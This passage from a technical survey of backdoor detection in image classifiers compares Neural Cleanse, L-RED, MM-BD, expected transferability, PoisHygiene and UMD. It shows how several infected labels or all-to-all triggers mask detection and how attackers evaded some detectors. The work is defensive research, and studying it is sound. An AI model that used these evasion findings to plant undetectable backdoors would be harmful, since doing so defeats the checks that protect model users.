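This measures masking directly, because only the reference distribution differs between the columns. Masking occurred even with a single source class, probably because those triggers often worked on other classes too. This effect, which Xiang and colleagues call collateral damage, gives several pairs with the same target unusually large scores.

The experiment also shows that the fitted distribution is fragile. A maximum-likelihood gamma fit depends on the mean of the scores and the mean of their logarithms, and a single large enough score can shift either mean by any amount. Its breakdown point is therefore close to zero, compared with about 50% for the MAD. The test is protected against only as many infected scores as it excludes from the fit.

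Leaving out $K-1$ scores is enough for an attack with one target label and any number of source classes, or for a small X2X attack that spreads $K-1$ pairs over several labels. But an all-to-all trigger infects $K$ pairs, one more than the test leaves out. Two triggers that each send all other classes to a different target label infect $2(K-1)$ pairs, or 18 of the 90 in a ten-class model. Nine of the 81 scores left in the fit are then infected, or 11%. In the experiment above, a share of about 10% cut detection roughly in half.

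This detector, often called PT-RED, did poorly in the comparison by Mirzaei and colleagues. Many of the attacks in that comparison used triggers that are not small additive changes, so the reference distribution may not be the cause of the poor results.

A related method suits a defender who has the training data and wants to clean it. In *Reverse Engineering Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (Xiang, Miller and Kesidis, 2020), the test considers each label $c$ in turn, leaves out the $K-1$ scores for pairs that lead to $c$, and fits a gamma distribution $G_c$ to the rest. It then computes

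$$p_c=1-G_c(r_{c,\max})^{K-1},\qquad p=1-(1-\min_c p_c)^{K}$$

where $r_{c,\max}$ is the largest score for label $c$. The second formula allows for having tested $K$ labels. The method found the right target in all 36 runs, which covered 18 attacks and two network architectures, with one false alarm in 12 clean runs. Each attack had one target label. If there were two, the infected scores of each would stay in the reference distribution used to judge the other.

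### Leaving out only the largest score

Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2020), in *L-RED*, return to one optimisation per label, which is much cheaper when there are many classes. They allow for attacks with few source classes by having the optimiser learn a weight for each class. It looks for a small additive change $v$ such that

$$\sum_{s\neq t}w_s\,q_{st}(v)\ge 0.9,\qquad \sum_{s\neq t}w_s=1,\quad w_s\ge 0$$

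where $q_{st}(v)$ is the share of class $s$ images that the change sends to $t$. Classes that are easy to redirect gradually gain weight, so a trigger that works on only one class can meet the requirement.

Label $t$'s score is $r_t=1/\lVert v_t\rVert_2$. L-RED fits a gamma distribution to all the scores except the largest and computes $p=1-G(r_{\max})^K$. With eight clean images per class, it detected all 60 backdoored CIFAR-10 models and raised no false alarms on ten clean ones. With two images per class, it detected 56 and raised one false alarm. The same test with equal weights detected only 37 of the 60, so the improvement came from better inversion. The test on class pairs detected only 29 with eight images per class, because a small change can redirect that few images even without a backdoor.

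Each of these attacks had a single target label. The weights might help L-RED recover an all-to-all trigger, since for each label the optimiser could concentrate on the one class that the trigger sends to that label. But every label would then have a large score, and after leaving one out, the reference distribution would still consist entirely of scores from infected labels.

Masking can return with only two infected labels. The norms in the table below are invented, and every infected label has a norm of 15. The $p$-values come from a gamma distribution fitted by maximum likelihood to the reciprocals of the norms, leaving out one of the largest reciprocals. The last column shows the results of Neural Cleanse's test on the same norms.

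| Infected labels | Clean norms | $1-G(r_{\max})^K$ | Anomaly index of an infected label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 70, 80, 90, 100 | Almost 0 | 4.38 |
| 2 of 5 | 80, 90, 100 | 0.21 | 2.19 |
| 1 of 10 | 60, 70, 75, 80, 85, 90, 95, 100, 110 | Almost 0 | 3.64 |
| 2 of 10 | 70, 75, 80, 85, 90, 95, 100, 110 | 0.03 | 3.64 |
| 3 of 10 | 70, 80, 85, 90, 95, 100, 110 | 0.30 | 3.04 |

With two of five labels infected, the test leaves out one infected score, but the other widens the fitted distribution so much that neither stands out. With ten labels, a second infected label raises $p$ from nearly zero to 0.03, still just below the detection threshold of 0.05, and a third raises it to 0.30. The MAD flags the infected labels in all five rows. Leaving out one score and fitting a distribution to the rest was meant to improve on the MAD, but it can do worse when several labels are infected.

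L-RED can also flag clean models too often. It drops the largest score without the correction that Xiang and colleagues used for pairs, so the fitted distribution is too narrow and $p$ tends to be too small. Suppose ten clean scores follow an exponential distribution, the simplest gamma distribution, and the defender estimates only its mean. The test would then flag about 16% of clean models instead of the intended 5%.

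A defender could leave out more scores, but would have to guess how many labels are infected. If the guess is too low, infected scores stay in the fit, and if it is high, few scores remain. With ten labels, for example, leaving out four means estimating both parameters of the gamma distribution from six scores.

### Replacing trigger size with the maximum margin

Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2022), in *MM-BD*, change the score itself. (The lead author is Hang Wang. Bolun Wang led the work on Neural Cleanse.) Before a classifier outputs probabilities, it computes a raw score for each label, called a logit. Write $g_c(x)$ for the logit of label $c$ on image $x$. The maximum margin of $c$ is the furthest that its logit can rise above all the others:

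$$r_c=\max_x\Big[g_c(x)-\max_{k\neq c}g_k(x)\Big]$$

The maximum is over every possible image, including ones that look like noise. MM-BD approximates it by gradient ascent from 30 random starting images per label. The method requires no clean images and no assumptions about the trigger's shape or size.

Hang Wang and colleagues expect the target label to have an unusually large margin because the same pattern recurs in many poisoned training images. The network overfits to it, raising the target's logit and lowering the others. They illustrate this with a linear model. Suppose the model prefers the true class $s$ to the target $t$ by at least $\tau$ on a clean image $x$, and prefers $t$ to $s$ by at least $\tau$ once the trigger $v$ is added. Adding the two inequalities cancels $x$ and gives

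$$g_t(v)-g_s(v)\ge 2\tau$$

The trigger alone therefore produces a gap between the two logits at least twice as large as the one guaranteed for ordinary images.

This argument does not apply to a single all-to-all trigger. The same $v$ would have to raise label 1 above label 0 by $2\tau$, label 2 above label 1, and so on until label 0 was above label 9. Those differences must sum to zero, so they cannot all be positive. A deep network is not linear and can learn such a mapping, but the argument does not imply that the margins will then be large.

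With one target label, MM-BD worked on a wide range of triggers. On CIFAR-10 it detected between 76.7% and 100% of the 30 models in each of ten attack settings. It also flagged eight of ten models with IAD's varying triggers and all ten with WaNet's warped images. PT-RED detected at least 93% of the additive triggers in the same comparison but at most 23% of the opaque patches.

The final step is close to L-RED's. MM-BD fits a gamma distribution to all the margins except the largest and computes $p=1-G(r_{\max})^{K-1}$. These are the limits of the four tests, assuming that infected labels or pairs have the largest scores:

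| Test | Formula for $p$ | Scores left out of the fit | When the reference distribution is clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class pairs | $1-G(r_{\max})^{K(K-1)}$ | The $K-1$ largest | One infected label, or up to $K-1$ infected pairs |
| Class pairs with access to training data | $1-(1-\min_c p_c)^K$ | All $K-1$ for the label under test | One infected label |
| L-RED | $1-G(r_{\max})^K$ | The largest | One infected label |
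| MM-BD | $1-G(r_{\max})^{K-1}$ | The largest | One infected label |

Hang Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison fails when every label is infected, and call unsupervised detection in that case "clearly an ill-posed problem". Their only test with several target labels used ten CIFAR-10 models in which every label was a target. They call these attacks all-to-all, but each source-target pair had its own patch, so the test does not show what happens when all the pairs share one trigger.

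The margins in those models were still abnormally large compared with those of ten clean classifiers. Over false-alarm rates up to 25%, the area under the detection curve was 0.247 out of a possible 0.25, so the margins separated backdoored models from clean ones almost perfectly. Only the comparison within each model failed, as it does for mask norms when every label has its own trigger, so the defender needs a threshold from outside the model.

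An attacker who knows the detector and controls the training can evade MM-BD even with one target label. In the stronger of two such tests, the backdoored model had a $p$-value of 0.34, well above the 0.05 detection threshold. Its trigger still succeeded on 96.04% of images, and its accuracy on clean images was 88.75%, about three percentage points below that of an ordinary model. The main drawback for the attacker was computing time, which might deter only a casual attacker. One pass through the data took 642 minutes, compared with 35 minutes for an entire ordinary training run of 60 passes.

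Removal was more successful than detection in some of these cases. Hang Wang and colleagues also propose a repair that uses a few clean images to limit how strongly each neuron can respond, so the defender doesn't have to decide which labels are infected. It reduced average attack success to 1.7% in the models where every label was a target, and to 2.3% in those from the weaker evasion test. However, it had almost no effect on attacks that used a faint chessboard pattern when the defender had 20 clean images per class.

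### Other measures of spread

A defender can also keep every score and replace the MAD. Mask norms are asymmetrically distributed, so one option is the double MAD, which measures spread separately on each side of the median. The defender then divides a low norm's distance from the median by the median distance of the low norms only.

This makes masking worse, because the infected labels are all on the low side. If they make up a share $\varepsilon$ of all labels, they make up $2\varepsilon$ of the lower half. The lower-side MAD therefore breaks down at 25% instead of 50%. Using only the upper side does the opposite, since the norms above the median are all clean as long as fewer than half the labels are infected. For the earlier invented ten-label models, the lowest norm gets these anomaly indices:

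| Infected labels | Ordinary MAD | Lower-side MAD | Upper-side MAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.64 | 3.64 | 3.64 |
| 3 | 3.04 | 0.73 | 3.64 |
| 4 | 1.35 | 0.74 | 2.02 |

When three labels are infected, the ordinary MAD flags all three, but the double MAD flags none. When four are infected, the upper-side MAD flags one and the other versions flag none.

If clean norms are normally distributed and 40% of labels are infected, the upper-side MAD flags a label only when its norm is at least 4.5 standard deviations below the clean mean, compared with 6.7 for the ordinary MAD. But the median still falls as more labels are infected, so the limit remains 50%. The upper-side version also assumes that clean norms spread equally in both directions. A long tail of small clean norms would cause false alarms, and a long tail of large ones would hide triggers.

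Rousseeuw and Croux proposed two other replacements, $S_n$ and $Q_n$, which measure the distances between data points directly instead of their distances from the median:

$$S_n=1.1926\,\operatorname{med}_i\operatorname{med}_j|n_i-n_j|,\qquad Q_n=2.2219\,\{|n_i-n_j|:i<j\}_{(k)}$$

$Q_n$ uses the $k$-th smallest distance between pairs of points, where $k$ is about a quarter of the number of pairs. On normal data, $S_n$ has an efficiency of 58% and $Q_n$ has 82%, compared with 37% for the MAD, so both give a steadier estimate when there are few labels. This could reduce false alarms caused by an accidentally small MAD.

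$S_n$ and $Q_n$ help much less with masking, because both have the same 50% breakdown point as the MAD. In the example with four infected labels, the lowest norm scores 1.26 with $S_n$ and 1.35 with $Q_n$, using the constants above, compared with 1.35 with the MAD.

A simpler rule ignores the spread and flags any norm below a fixed fraction of the median, such as a quarter. An inflated MAD doesn't affect this rule, but the backdoored labels still lower the median. In the same example, the median is 75 and the cutoff is 18.75, so the rule catches the labels with norms of 15 and 18 but misses those at 20 and 22.

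The right fraction depends on how much clean norms vary. If they are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 20% of the median, the quarter rule flags about one clean label in 10,000. If the standard deviation is 40% of the median, it flags about 3% of clean labels. The rule also misses any trigger whose recovered norm is more than a quarter of the median, even when the clean norms are so similar that its label is an obvious outlier.

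### False alarms and the number of labels

The threshold of 2 stays the same however many labels the defender tests. Under the normal model, each label in a clean model has a 2.3% chance of a false flag, so a clean model with $N$ independent labels has at least one false flag with probability $1-0.977^N$, or about 63% for the 43 traffic signs.

The *MM-BD* experiments include false-alarm rates for Neural Cleanse on four datasets, measured on 30 clean models each, or ten for TinyImageNet:

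| Dataset | Labels | Predicted false-alarm rate | Measured false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 21% | 43% |
| GTSRB | 43 | 63% | 33% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 90% | 47% |
| TinyImageNet | 200 | 99% | 70% |

The highest rate occurred with the most labels, but the prediction is otherwise poor. This may be partly because Hang Wang and colleagues tuned the thresholds of competing methods for best performance, so the cutoff was not necessarily 2. The labels also share a network and a set of clean images, so their independence is doubtful.

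The optimiser's settings also affect the number of false alarms. Xiang and colleagues ran four versions of Neural Cleanse on 25 clean CIFAR-10 models and got false-alarm rates from 4% to 28%. The 23 false flags in the YouTube Face model amount to 1.8% of its clean labels, close to the predicted 2.3%. But the faster search by Bolun Wang and colleagues flagged only nine clean labels in the same model.

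To limit the chance of any false flag in a clean model to $\beta$, the defender can raise the threshold to

$$c=\Phi^{-1}\!\big((1-\beta)^{1/N}\big)$$

For $\beta=0.05$, $c$ is about 2.6 with 10 labels, 3.0 with 43 and 3.9 with 1,283. The order-statistic tests already correct for the number of labels. For example, $1-G(r_{\max})^N<\beta$ is equivalent to $G(r_{\max})>(1-\beta)^{1/N}$, which gives the formula for $c$ if $G$ is the standard normal distribution.

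The correction can cause missed detections even without masking. For the YouTube Face model, the corrected threshold is 3.94, and the infected label's anomaly index was 3.91. The defender would have avoided most or all of the 23 false flags but missed the backdoor.

Masking increases the cost. An infected label must lie $k=b+1.4826\,c\,s$ standard deviations below the clean mean, where $b$ and $s$ are the fall of the median and the size of the MAD calculated earlier. A higher threshold multiplies the part that masking has already inflated:

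| Share of labels infected | Distance needed, threshold 2 | Threshold for 10 labels (2.57) | Threshold for 43 labels (3.04) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0% | 2.0 | 2.6 | 3.0 |
| 10% | 2.4 | 3.1 | 3.6 |
| 18.6% | 3.0 | 3.7 | 4.4 |
| 30% | 4.2 | 5.3 | 6.2 |
| 40% | 6.7 | 8.4 | 9.7 |

The zero-norm limit, which is the largest MAD at which the test can still flag a label, also falls from 34% of the median to 26% for 10 labels and 22% for 43 labels.

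*MM-BD* gives a measured example of the trade-off on CIFAR-10, for attacks with one target label:

| Threshold for $p$ | Backdoored models flagged | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 91.3% | 11.3% |
| 0.02 | 88.0% | 11.3% |
| 0.01 | 85.3% | 6.7% |
| 0.005 | 82.3% | 0% |

At the usual threshold of 0.05, the false-alarm rate was more than twice the intended 5%. Hang Wang and colleagues attribute this to having only nine margins to fit, although leaving out the largest score without correcting for it should also contribute. A better estimate would not remove some false alarms. When a clean model's training data contained far more images of one class than of the others, that class had an unusually large margin, and MM-BD flagged it.

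With one target label, a stricter threshold lowered the detection rate by nine percentage points and eliminated the false alarms. That trade-off is reasonable for some defenders, but countering masking requires a looser threshold. In the example with four infected labels out of ten, the Neural Cleanse threshold would have to drop from 2 to below 1.19 to flag all four. Under the normal model, about 71% of clean ten-label models would then have at least one false flag.

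## Judging each label on its own

All the repairs so far compare labels with one another. A detector that scores each label on its own isn't limited in how many infected labels it can handle. But its threshold is harder to choose, because it can't use the other labels to estimate a normal score.

A fixed cutoff on the mask norm would not work across tasks. *Post-Training Detection of Backdoor Attacks for Two-Class and Multi-Attack Scenarios* (Xiang, Miller and Kesidis, 2022) compared norms from a large set of two-class models. The norms generally separated infected labels from clean ones within each dataset, but no single cutoff worked for every dataset. Masks for 96 × 96 images were usually larger than masks for 32 × 32 images, whether or not the label was infected. Xiang and colleagues therefore replaced the norm with a proportion, which always lies between 0 and 1.

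### Expected transferability

Their score measures how often a change that redirects one image also redirects another. In a two-class model, the defender tests label $t$ with clean images of the other class:

1. Take one image and find the smallest change that makes the model output $t$.
2. Apply the same change to each of the other images and record which of them also come out as $t$.
3. Repeat from new random starting points, adding to the record, until four runs in a row add nothing.
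4. Divide the number of recorded images by the number of other images.
5. Do this for every image and average the results.

The average is the expected transferability, or ET. The defender flags $t$ if it exceeds 1/2.

Suppose the defender has five images. For an infected label, the five changes might flip 4, 4, 3, 4 and 4 of the other four images, which gives an ET of 0.95. For a clean label, they might flip 0, 1, 0, 0 and 2, which gives 0.15. A trigger works on nearly every image, so if the search finds it for one image, it should work on the others too. Without a backdoor, the smallest change that flips an image usually depends on the details of that image.

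One version of the search looks for an additive change with a small L2 norm, and the other uses the mask and pattern of Neural Cleanse.

### Where the threshold of one half comes from

No optimiser finds the exact minimum, so the definition allows some slack $\eta$. Let $F(x)$ be the set of images that come out as $t$ under at least one of the changes that redirect $x$ and exceed the smallest such change by at most $\eta$. Draw two images $X$ and $Y$ independently from the same class. Then ET is the probability that $Y$ is in $F(X)$, and

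$$\mathrm{ET}=\tfrac12+\tfrac12\,(P_{\mathrm{MT}}-P_{\mathrm{NT}})$$

Here $P_{\mathrm{MT}}$ is the probability of mutual transfer, where $Y$ is in $F(X)$ and $X$ is in $F(Y)$, and $P_{\mathrm{NT}}$ is the probability of no transfer, where neither is true. The probability that $Y$ is in $F(X)$ plus the probability that $X$ is in $F(Y)$ equals the probability of at least one transfer, $1-P_{\mathrm{NT}}$, plus the probability of both, $P_{\mathrm{MT}}$. The first two probabilities are equal by symmetry, so each is half the total, which gives the identity.

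The identity holds for any classifier, with or without a backdoor. It implies that ET exceeds 1/2 exactly when mutual transfer is more common than no transfer, but not that ET is below 1/2 for clean labels. For that, Xiang and colleagues rely on the empirical observation that if $t$ is clean, more than half of all image pairs show no transfer. Mutual transfer must then be less common than no transfer, since the two probabilities cannot add up to more than 1.

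They checked this on one clean model from each of six datasets, with 50 image pairs per model. For most pairs, the smallest change that redirected both images was larger than the change either image needed alone. A similar check of the patch version used ten pairs in each of four models. These results are reasonable support, but they cover few models and do not guarantee that a new model would behave the same way.

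The proof of the 1/2 limit covers only a simplified classifier whose two classes lie in perpendicular subspaces and which assigns each point to the nearer subspace. For this classifier, the exact smallest change that changes the class of one image also changes the class of a second only if the second lies inside the sphere whose diameter runs from the origin to the first. Two different images cannot each lie inside the other's sphere, so the changes never transfer in both directions and ET cannot exceed 1/2.

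They also prove that $P_{\mathrm{MT}}$ approaches zero as the slack does, and the proof does not require the label to be clean. By the identity, a perfect optimiser would therefore give even infected labels an ET of at most 1/2. Suppose one image flips when the trigger reaches 60% of full strength and another needs 70%. The smallest change that flips the second image also flips the first, but the smallest change that flips the first does not flip the second. If every pair behaved like this, ET would be exactly 1/2.

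Detection therefore depends on the optimiser overshooting a little. Xiang and colleagues also prove that ET equals 1 if the slack is at least as large as a trigger that works on every image. So the slack must be large enough for the trigger to transfer both ways, but small enough that ordinary changes do not transfer. The threshold stays at 1/2 for every task, but the optimiser's step size still matters. Xiang and colleagues recommend small steps and say the defender can choose the size from the norms of the solutions, without knowing whether the model has a backdoor.

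### Results on two-class models

Two-class models are a hard test of judging each label on its own, because Neural Cleanse gives both labels an anomaly index of 0.67 whatever their norms. Xiang and colleagues made two-class tasks from six image datasets and used 20 clean images per class. They counted a backdoored model as detected only if ET identified every infected label.

| Dataset | Additive triggers detected | Patch triggers detected | Clean models flagged, additive version | Clean models flagged, patch version |
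|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 45 of 45 | 45 of 45 | 0 of 45 | 6 of 45 |
| CIFAR-100 | 18 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| STL-10 (larger photographs) | 16 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| TinyImageNet | 17 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 20 of 20 | Not tested | 0 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| MNIST | 20 of 20 | Not tested | 0 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| All | 136 of 145 | 103 of 105 | 0 of 145 | 14 of 145 |

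In 170 of the 250 backdoored models, both labels were infected, each with its own trigger. ET found both labels in 163 of these, or 96%. This is the best evidence that the number of infected labels does not affect the test, since these models had no clean label.

The patch version flagged about 10% of clean models, and 13% on CIFAR-10. A defender who does not know the trigger type would run both versions and get false alarms from both. Xiang and colleagues suspect that some classes have a distinctive feature that fits in a small mask. A mask that adds this feature to one image would then also work on others, as a trigger does.

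ET can also work with fewer images. In the CIFAR-10 tests with additive triggers, it detected about 80% of backdoored models using two images per class, with a false-alarm rate below 10%. Five images per class gave fairly good accuracy. In a separate test, the additive version detected all ten backdoors planted with correctly labelled training images and flagged none of ten clean models.

ET seems to miss backdoors when inversion fails to recover the trigger. In one model whose backdoor it missed, the change recovered for a randomly chosen image looked nothing like the planted trigger. This failure may be more common with large triggers. Neural Cleanse has to find a change that works on nearly all images, whereas ET starts with a change that has to work on only one. An ordinary adversarial change to a single image can be very small, so the optimiser may find that instead of a large trigger.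 The patches in these experiments covered about 1% of the image or less, so ET was not tested on the large squares that defeated Neural Cleanse.

### More than two classes

With more classes, the defender tests each label by pooling the images of all the others and treating them as one class. Xiang and colleagues planted one, two or three additive triggers, each with its own target label, and report the highest ET of any label in the model:

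| Dataset | One infected label | Two | Three | Clean model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.27 |
| STL-10 | 0.65 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.004 |

The threshold of 1/2 separates the backdoored models from the clean ones, but each cell contains a single model. A high maximum shows that ET flagged at least one label, but not that it found all of them. Three infected labels are also not many, as Neural Cleanse could still detect three out of ten on digits.

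An appendix to the same paper has a more useful comparison, on ten five-class tasks made from CIFAR-10. It includes the pair-based detector that leaves the largest scores out of its reference distribution, and a version of that detector that uses the MAD instead:

| Detector | One infected label | Two infected labels | Clean models passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ET | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
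| Class pairs, largest scores left out | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Same inversion method, MAD | 6 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

The pair-based detector failed with two target labels, as expected, because four of the 16 scores left in its reference distribution were infected. The MAD version did little better with 40% of the labels infected. ET used the same kind of inversion and the same number of images, so the difference comes from the scoring.

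Judging each label on its own takes a much longer search. With one image per class, testing every label of a CIFAR-100 model means optimising a change at least four times for each of 9,900 combinations of label and image. Neural Cleanse needs only 100 optimisations, although each uses many images. The face model, with 1,283 labels, would need at least 6.6 million. Xiang and colleagues suggest using a random subset of the images when there are many classes. With 20 images in total, the face model would need about 100,000 optimisations.

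### Why pooling hides an all-to-all trigger

In every multi-class test of ET, each trigger sent all the other classes to a single target class. Pooling suits such attacks, but an all-to-all trigger sends only one class in the pool to the label under test.

We can estimate the effect on ET. Let $a$ be the share of pooled images that the trigger sends to label $t$. The search can find the trigger only when it starts from one of these images, which happens with probability $a$. The trigger then redirects only a share $a$ of the other images, so it contributes about $a^2$ to ET. These are the values for a ten-class model in which ordinary changes never transfer:

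| Source classes that the trigger sends to the label | Share of the pool, $a$ | Approximate ET |
|---|---|---|
| 9 of 9 (all-to-one) | 100% | 1.00 |
| 7 of 9 | 78% | 0.60 |
| 6 of 9 | 67% | 0.44 |
| 1 of 9 (all-to-all) | 11% | 0.01 |

ET exceeds 1/2 only if the trigger sends at least 71% of the pooled images to the label, which means seven of the nine classes. An all-to-all trigger sends far fewer to each label. Even if ordinary changes transferred 27% of the time, as in the clean CIFAR-100 model, each label's ET would be only about 0.28.

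Counting every label change, not just changes to $t$, would help a little. An all-to-all trigger changes the label of every image, so its contribution would rise from $a^2$ to $a$, or 11%. But eight of the nine classes would still lead the search to ordinary changes.

In a two-class model, the pool contains only one class, so ET should detect an all-to-all trigger. With three classes, $a$ is 1/2 and the trigger contributes only 1/4, so ET would probably miss the all-to-all sticker in the three-sign example. The defender could avoid this dilution by testing one source class at a time.

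### Comparing a model with a repaired copy

Another way to judge a label is to compare it with the same label in a different version of the model. *Pick your Poison* proposes calibrated trigger inversion, which first uses a small set of trusted images to make a repaired copy of the suspect model. The repair trains the copy to stay accurate and close to the original weights while changing how it represents the images internally. This change should disrupt a backdoor that the trusted images do not activate.

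For each label $t$, the optimiser then looks for a pattern $\Delta$ that sends images to $t$ in the original model $f$ but leaves the correct label $y$ unchanged in the repaired copy $f^*$:

$$\min_{\Delta}\;\ell\big(t,f(x\oplus\Delta)\big)+\ell\big(y,f^*(x\oplus\Delta)\big)$$

The symbol $\oplus$ means applying the pattern to the image. The two models are nearly identical, so an ordinary adversarial pattern should fool both, but the planted trigger should fool only the original. This is meant to stop the optimiser from converging on a pattern such as the airplane that Neural Cleanse recovered for a clean label.

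*Pick your Poison* describes the score as a difference in success rates, but its pseudocode seems to contain a mistake. The pseudocode takes the share of images that the original model classifies as $t$ and subtracts the share that the copy classifies correctly. A perfect trigger would then score 1 − 1 = 0. Subtracting the share that the copy classifies as $t$ would match the description better.

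Each label's score does not depend on the other labels, so masking cannot occur as long as the repair weakens every backdoor. *Pick your Poison* does not test this, because each of its attacks has only one target label. It reports the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored model scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

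| Trigger | AUC, CIFAR-10 | AUC, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Patch (BadNets) | 0.76 | 0.97 |
| Adaptive patch | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| Adaptive blend | 0.65 | 0.95 |
| Adversarially crafted pattern | 0.68 | 0.55 |
| Imitated reflection | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Warping (WaNet) | 0.65 | 0.63 |

In tests with patch triggers, the method beat Neural Cleanse for every number of poisoned images. But the results on CIFAR-10 are modest, and an AUC does not give the defender a threshold. To choose one, the defender would need to know how clean models score, which ET was designed to avoid.

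Detection was also harder when the attacker poisoned fewer images. On CIFAR-10, a patch trigger planted with 20 poisoned images succeeded 99% of the time, and the AUC was 0.80. With five images, it still succeeded 69% of the time, but the AUC fell to 0.56. An attacker who spreads a fixed number of poisoned images over many labels might therefore make each backdoor harder to find, even though the labels do not mask one another.

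The detector can work even when the repair is incomplete. For CLIP models, the repair failed to remove most of the backdoors when the defender had 1% of the training data, but the detector still identified the models reliably. A backdoor planted by an attacker who controlled the whole training process was harder to detect. Its success rate was still at least 75% after the repair, and the detector's AUC was at most 0.66.

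Calibrated inversion would probably struggle with an all-to-all trigger, because it still looks for one pattern that works on every class.

### Comparing a model with clean models

Guo, Wang and Liu (2020), in *PoisHygiene*, use separately trained clean models as the reference. For each label $t$, their optimiser starts from random noise and looks for an image that the suspect model $f$ assigns to $t$ but a clean model $g$ does not:

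$$\min_x\;\ell\big(t,f(x)\big)-\lambda\,\ell\big(t,g(x)\big)$$

If $t$ is infected, an image containing the trigger can satisfy both terms, because the clean model never learned the trigger. An attempt succeeds if the suspect model gives $t$ a probability of at least 82% and the clean model's loss is at least half of its maximum. The defender makes 100 attempts and flags the label if more than half succeed.

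The clean models don't need to be very accurate. For traffic signs, 76% accuracy was enough, although the best models reach 98%. But training such a model still took 22% to 30% of the dataset, far more clean data than Neural Cleanse needs.

Guo and colleagues ran the most direct comparison of PoisHygiene and Neural Cleanse on models with many infected labels. When 12 or more of the 43 traffic-sign labels were infected, Neural Cleanse found none of them, which agrees with the earlier finding that detection became very difficult beyond eight infected labels. PoisHygiene had a much higher detection rate and no false alarms, even though Guo and colleagues judged each model by its lowest-scoring infected label.

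They also say that ABS, the detector that stimulates individual neurons, has the same weakness as Neural Cleanse. They give no figures for ABS with several infected labels and argue only that its developers designed and tested it for one. That is not enough to show that ABS fails with several. In their single-label test, ABS identified the infected label by the success rate of its reconstructed trigger, and that rate does not obviously depend on how many other labels are infected.

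PoisHygiene might detect an all-to-all trigger, because each attempt needs only one image rather than a change that works on every class. In the digit example, a 2 with the trigger on it would satisfy both terms for label 3, and a similar image exists for every other label. But the optimiser would have to produce both the digit and the trigger from noise, and Guo and colleagues do not report testing this.

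The method depends heavily on how well the clean models match the suspect one. On CIFAR-10, its false-alarm rate was 40% with one clean model, because two clean networks can disagree about many unusual images. Using several clean models reduced the rate to 10%, but with six or more, infected labels could score below the 50% threshold.

An attacker with access to the clean models can evade the test. Guo and colleagues designed large, conspicuous triggers that the clean models also tended to assign to the target label. With these triggers, only 5% to 33% of attempts succeeded for the infected labels, so PoisHygiene missed the backdoors on all four datasets.

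## Scoring source-target pairs together

Inverting a trigger for each source-target pair should recover a small change even in an all-to-all attack, where searching label by label fails. But the defender then has $K(K-1)$ sizes to judge, and some clean pairs also have small triggers because their classes look alike. In *UMD* (Unsupervised Model Detection), Xiang and colleagues add a second kind of evidence. An X2X attack uses only one trigger, so the trigger recovered for one infected pair should also work on the other infected pairs. There is no reason to expect a small change that happens to turn one class into a similar one to work on other pairs.

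### How often one pair's trigger works on another

UMD first inverts a trigger for every ordered pair of classes, using only clean images of the source class. Any inversion method can be used. In the main experiments, Xiang and colleagues ran UMD once with the mask and pattern of Neural Cleanse and once with a small additive change, and flagged a model if either run detected a backdoor.

Both runs required the trigger to succeed on 90% of the source images, compared with more than 99% in Neural Cleanse. The lower threshold suits all-to-all attacks because the network still has to distinguish a 2 from a 7 to turn a triggered 2 into a 3 and a triggered 7 into an 8. The trigger is therefore unlikely to succeed more often than the network classifies clean images correctly. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy was about 93%, and the all-to-all triggers succeeded 87% to 91% of the time on average.

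Write $a=(s_a,t_a)$ for a pair and $\delta_a$ for the trigger recovered for it. The transferability from pair $a$ to pair $b$ is the share of clean images from $b$'s source class that $a$'s trigger sends to $b$'s target:

$$T_{ab}=\frac{1}{|D_{s_b}|}\sum_{x\in D_{s_b}}\mathbb{1}\big[f(\delta_a(x))=t_b\big]$$

In a digit classifier whose trigger turns each $i$ into $i+1$, the trigger recovered for the pair (2, 3) should also turn most 7s into 8s, which makes the transferability from (2, 3) to (7, 8) close to 1. In a clean model, a change that turns 2s into 3s should leave most 7s as they are.

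Xiang and colleagues prove part of this. If the attack succeeds perfectly and the inversion is optimal, an infected pair's trigger transfers to another infected pair at least as well as to any clean pair. Real attacks and optimisers only approximate these conditions, so the proof supports using the statistic but does not guarantee detection.

For additive triggers, UMD did better with fewer than the default ten clean images per class, as long as it had more than one. This is because a trigger optimised on many images of a class tends to contain features of the target class. Those features also work on other source classes, which raises the transferability between clean pairs that share a target. Xiang and colleagues suggest starting with about 15 images and halving the number until few transferabilities are high.

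### Growing a set of pairs

UMD then looks for a set $A$ of pairs whose triggers work on each other but not on pairs outside the set. It maximises

$$H(A)=\min_{a\in A}\frac{\sum_{b\in A\setminus a}(T_{ab}+T_{ba})}{2(|A|-1)}\;-\;\max_{c\notin A}\frac{\sum_{a\in A}T_{ac}}{|A|}$$

The first term is the average transferability, in both directions, between the set's worst member and the other members. The second is the average transferability from the set to the outside pair that it affects most. As in any X2X attack, no two pairs in the set may share a source class, so the set contains at most $K$ pairs.

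Checking every possible set would take too long, so the algorithm starts with the two pairs with the highest transferability between them, repeatedly adds the pair that gives the largest $H$, and keeps the best set of three or more pairs. Xiang and colleagues repeat this from five starting points to reduce the risk of a poor solution.

Suppose a classifier recognizes only the digits 0 to 3, and a trigger turns 0 into 1, 1 into 2, 2 into 3 and 3 into 0. Four of the 12 source-target pairs are then infected. Assume each infected pair's trigger has a transferability of 0.9 to the other infected pairs and 0.05 to every clean pair, and each clean pair's trigger also has a transferability of 0.05 to the infected pairs.

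| Set | First term | Second term | $H$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three infected pairs | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Three infected pairs and one clean pair | 0.05 | 0.69 | −0.64 |
| All four infected pairs | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.85 |

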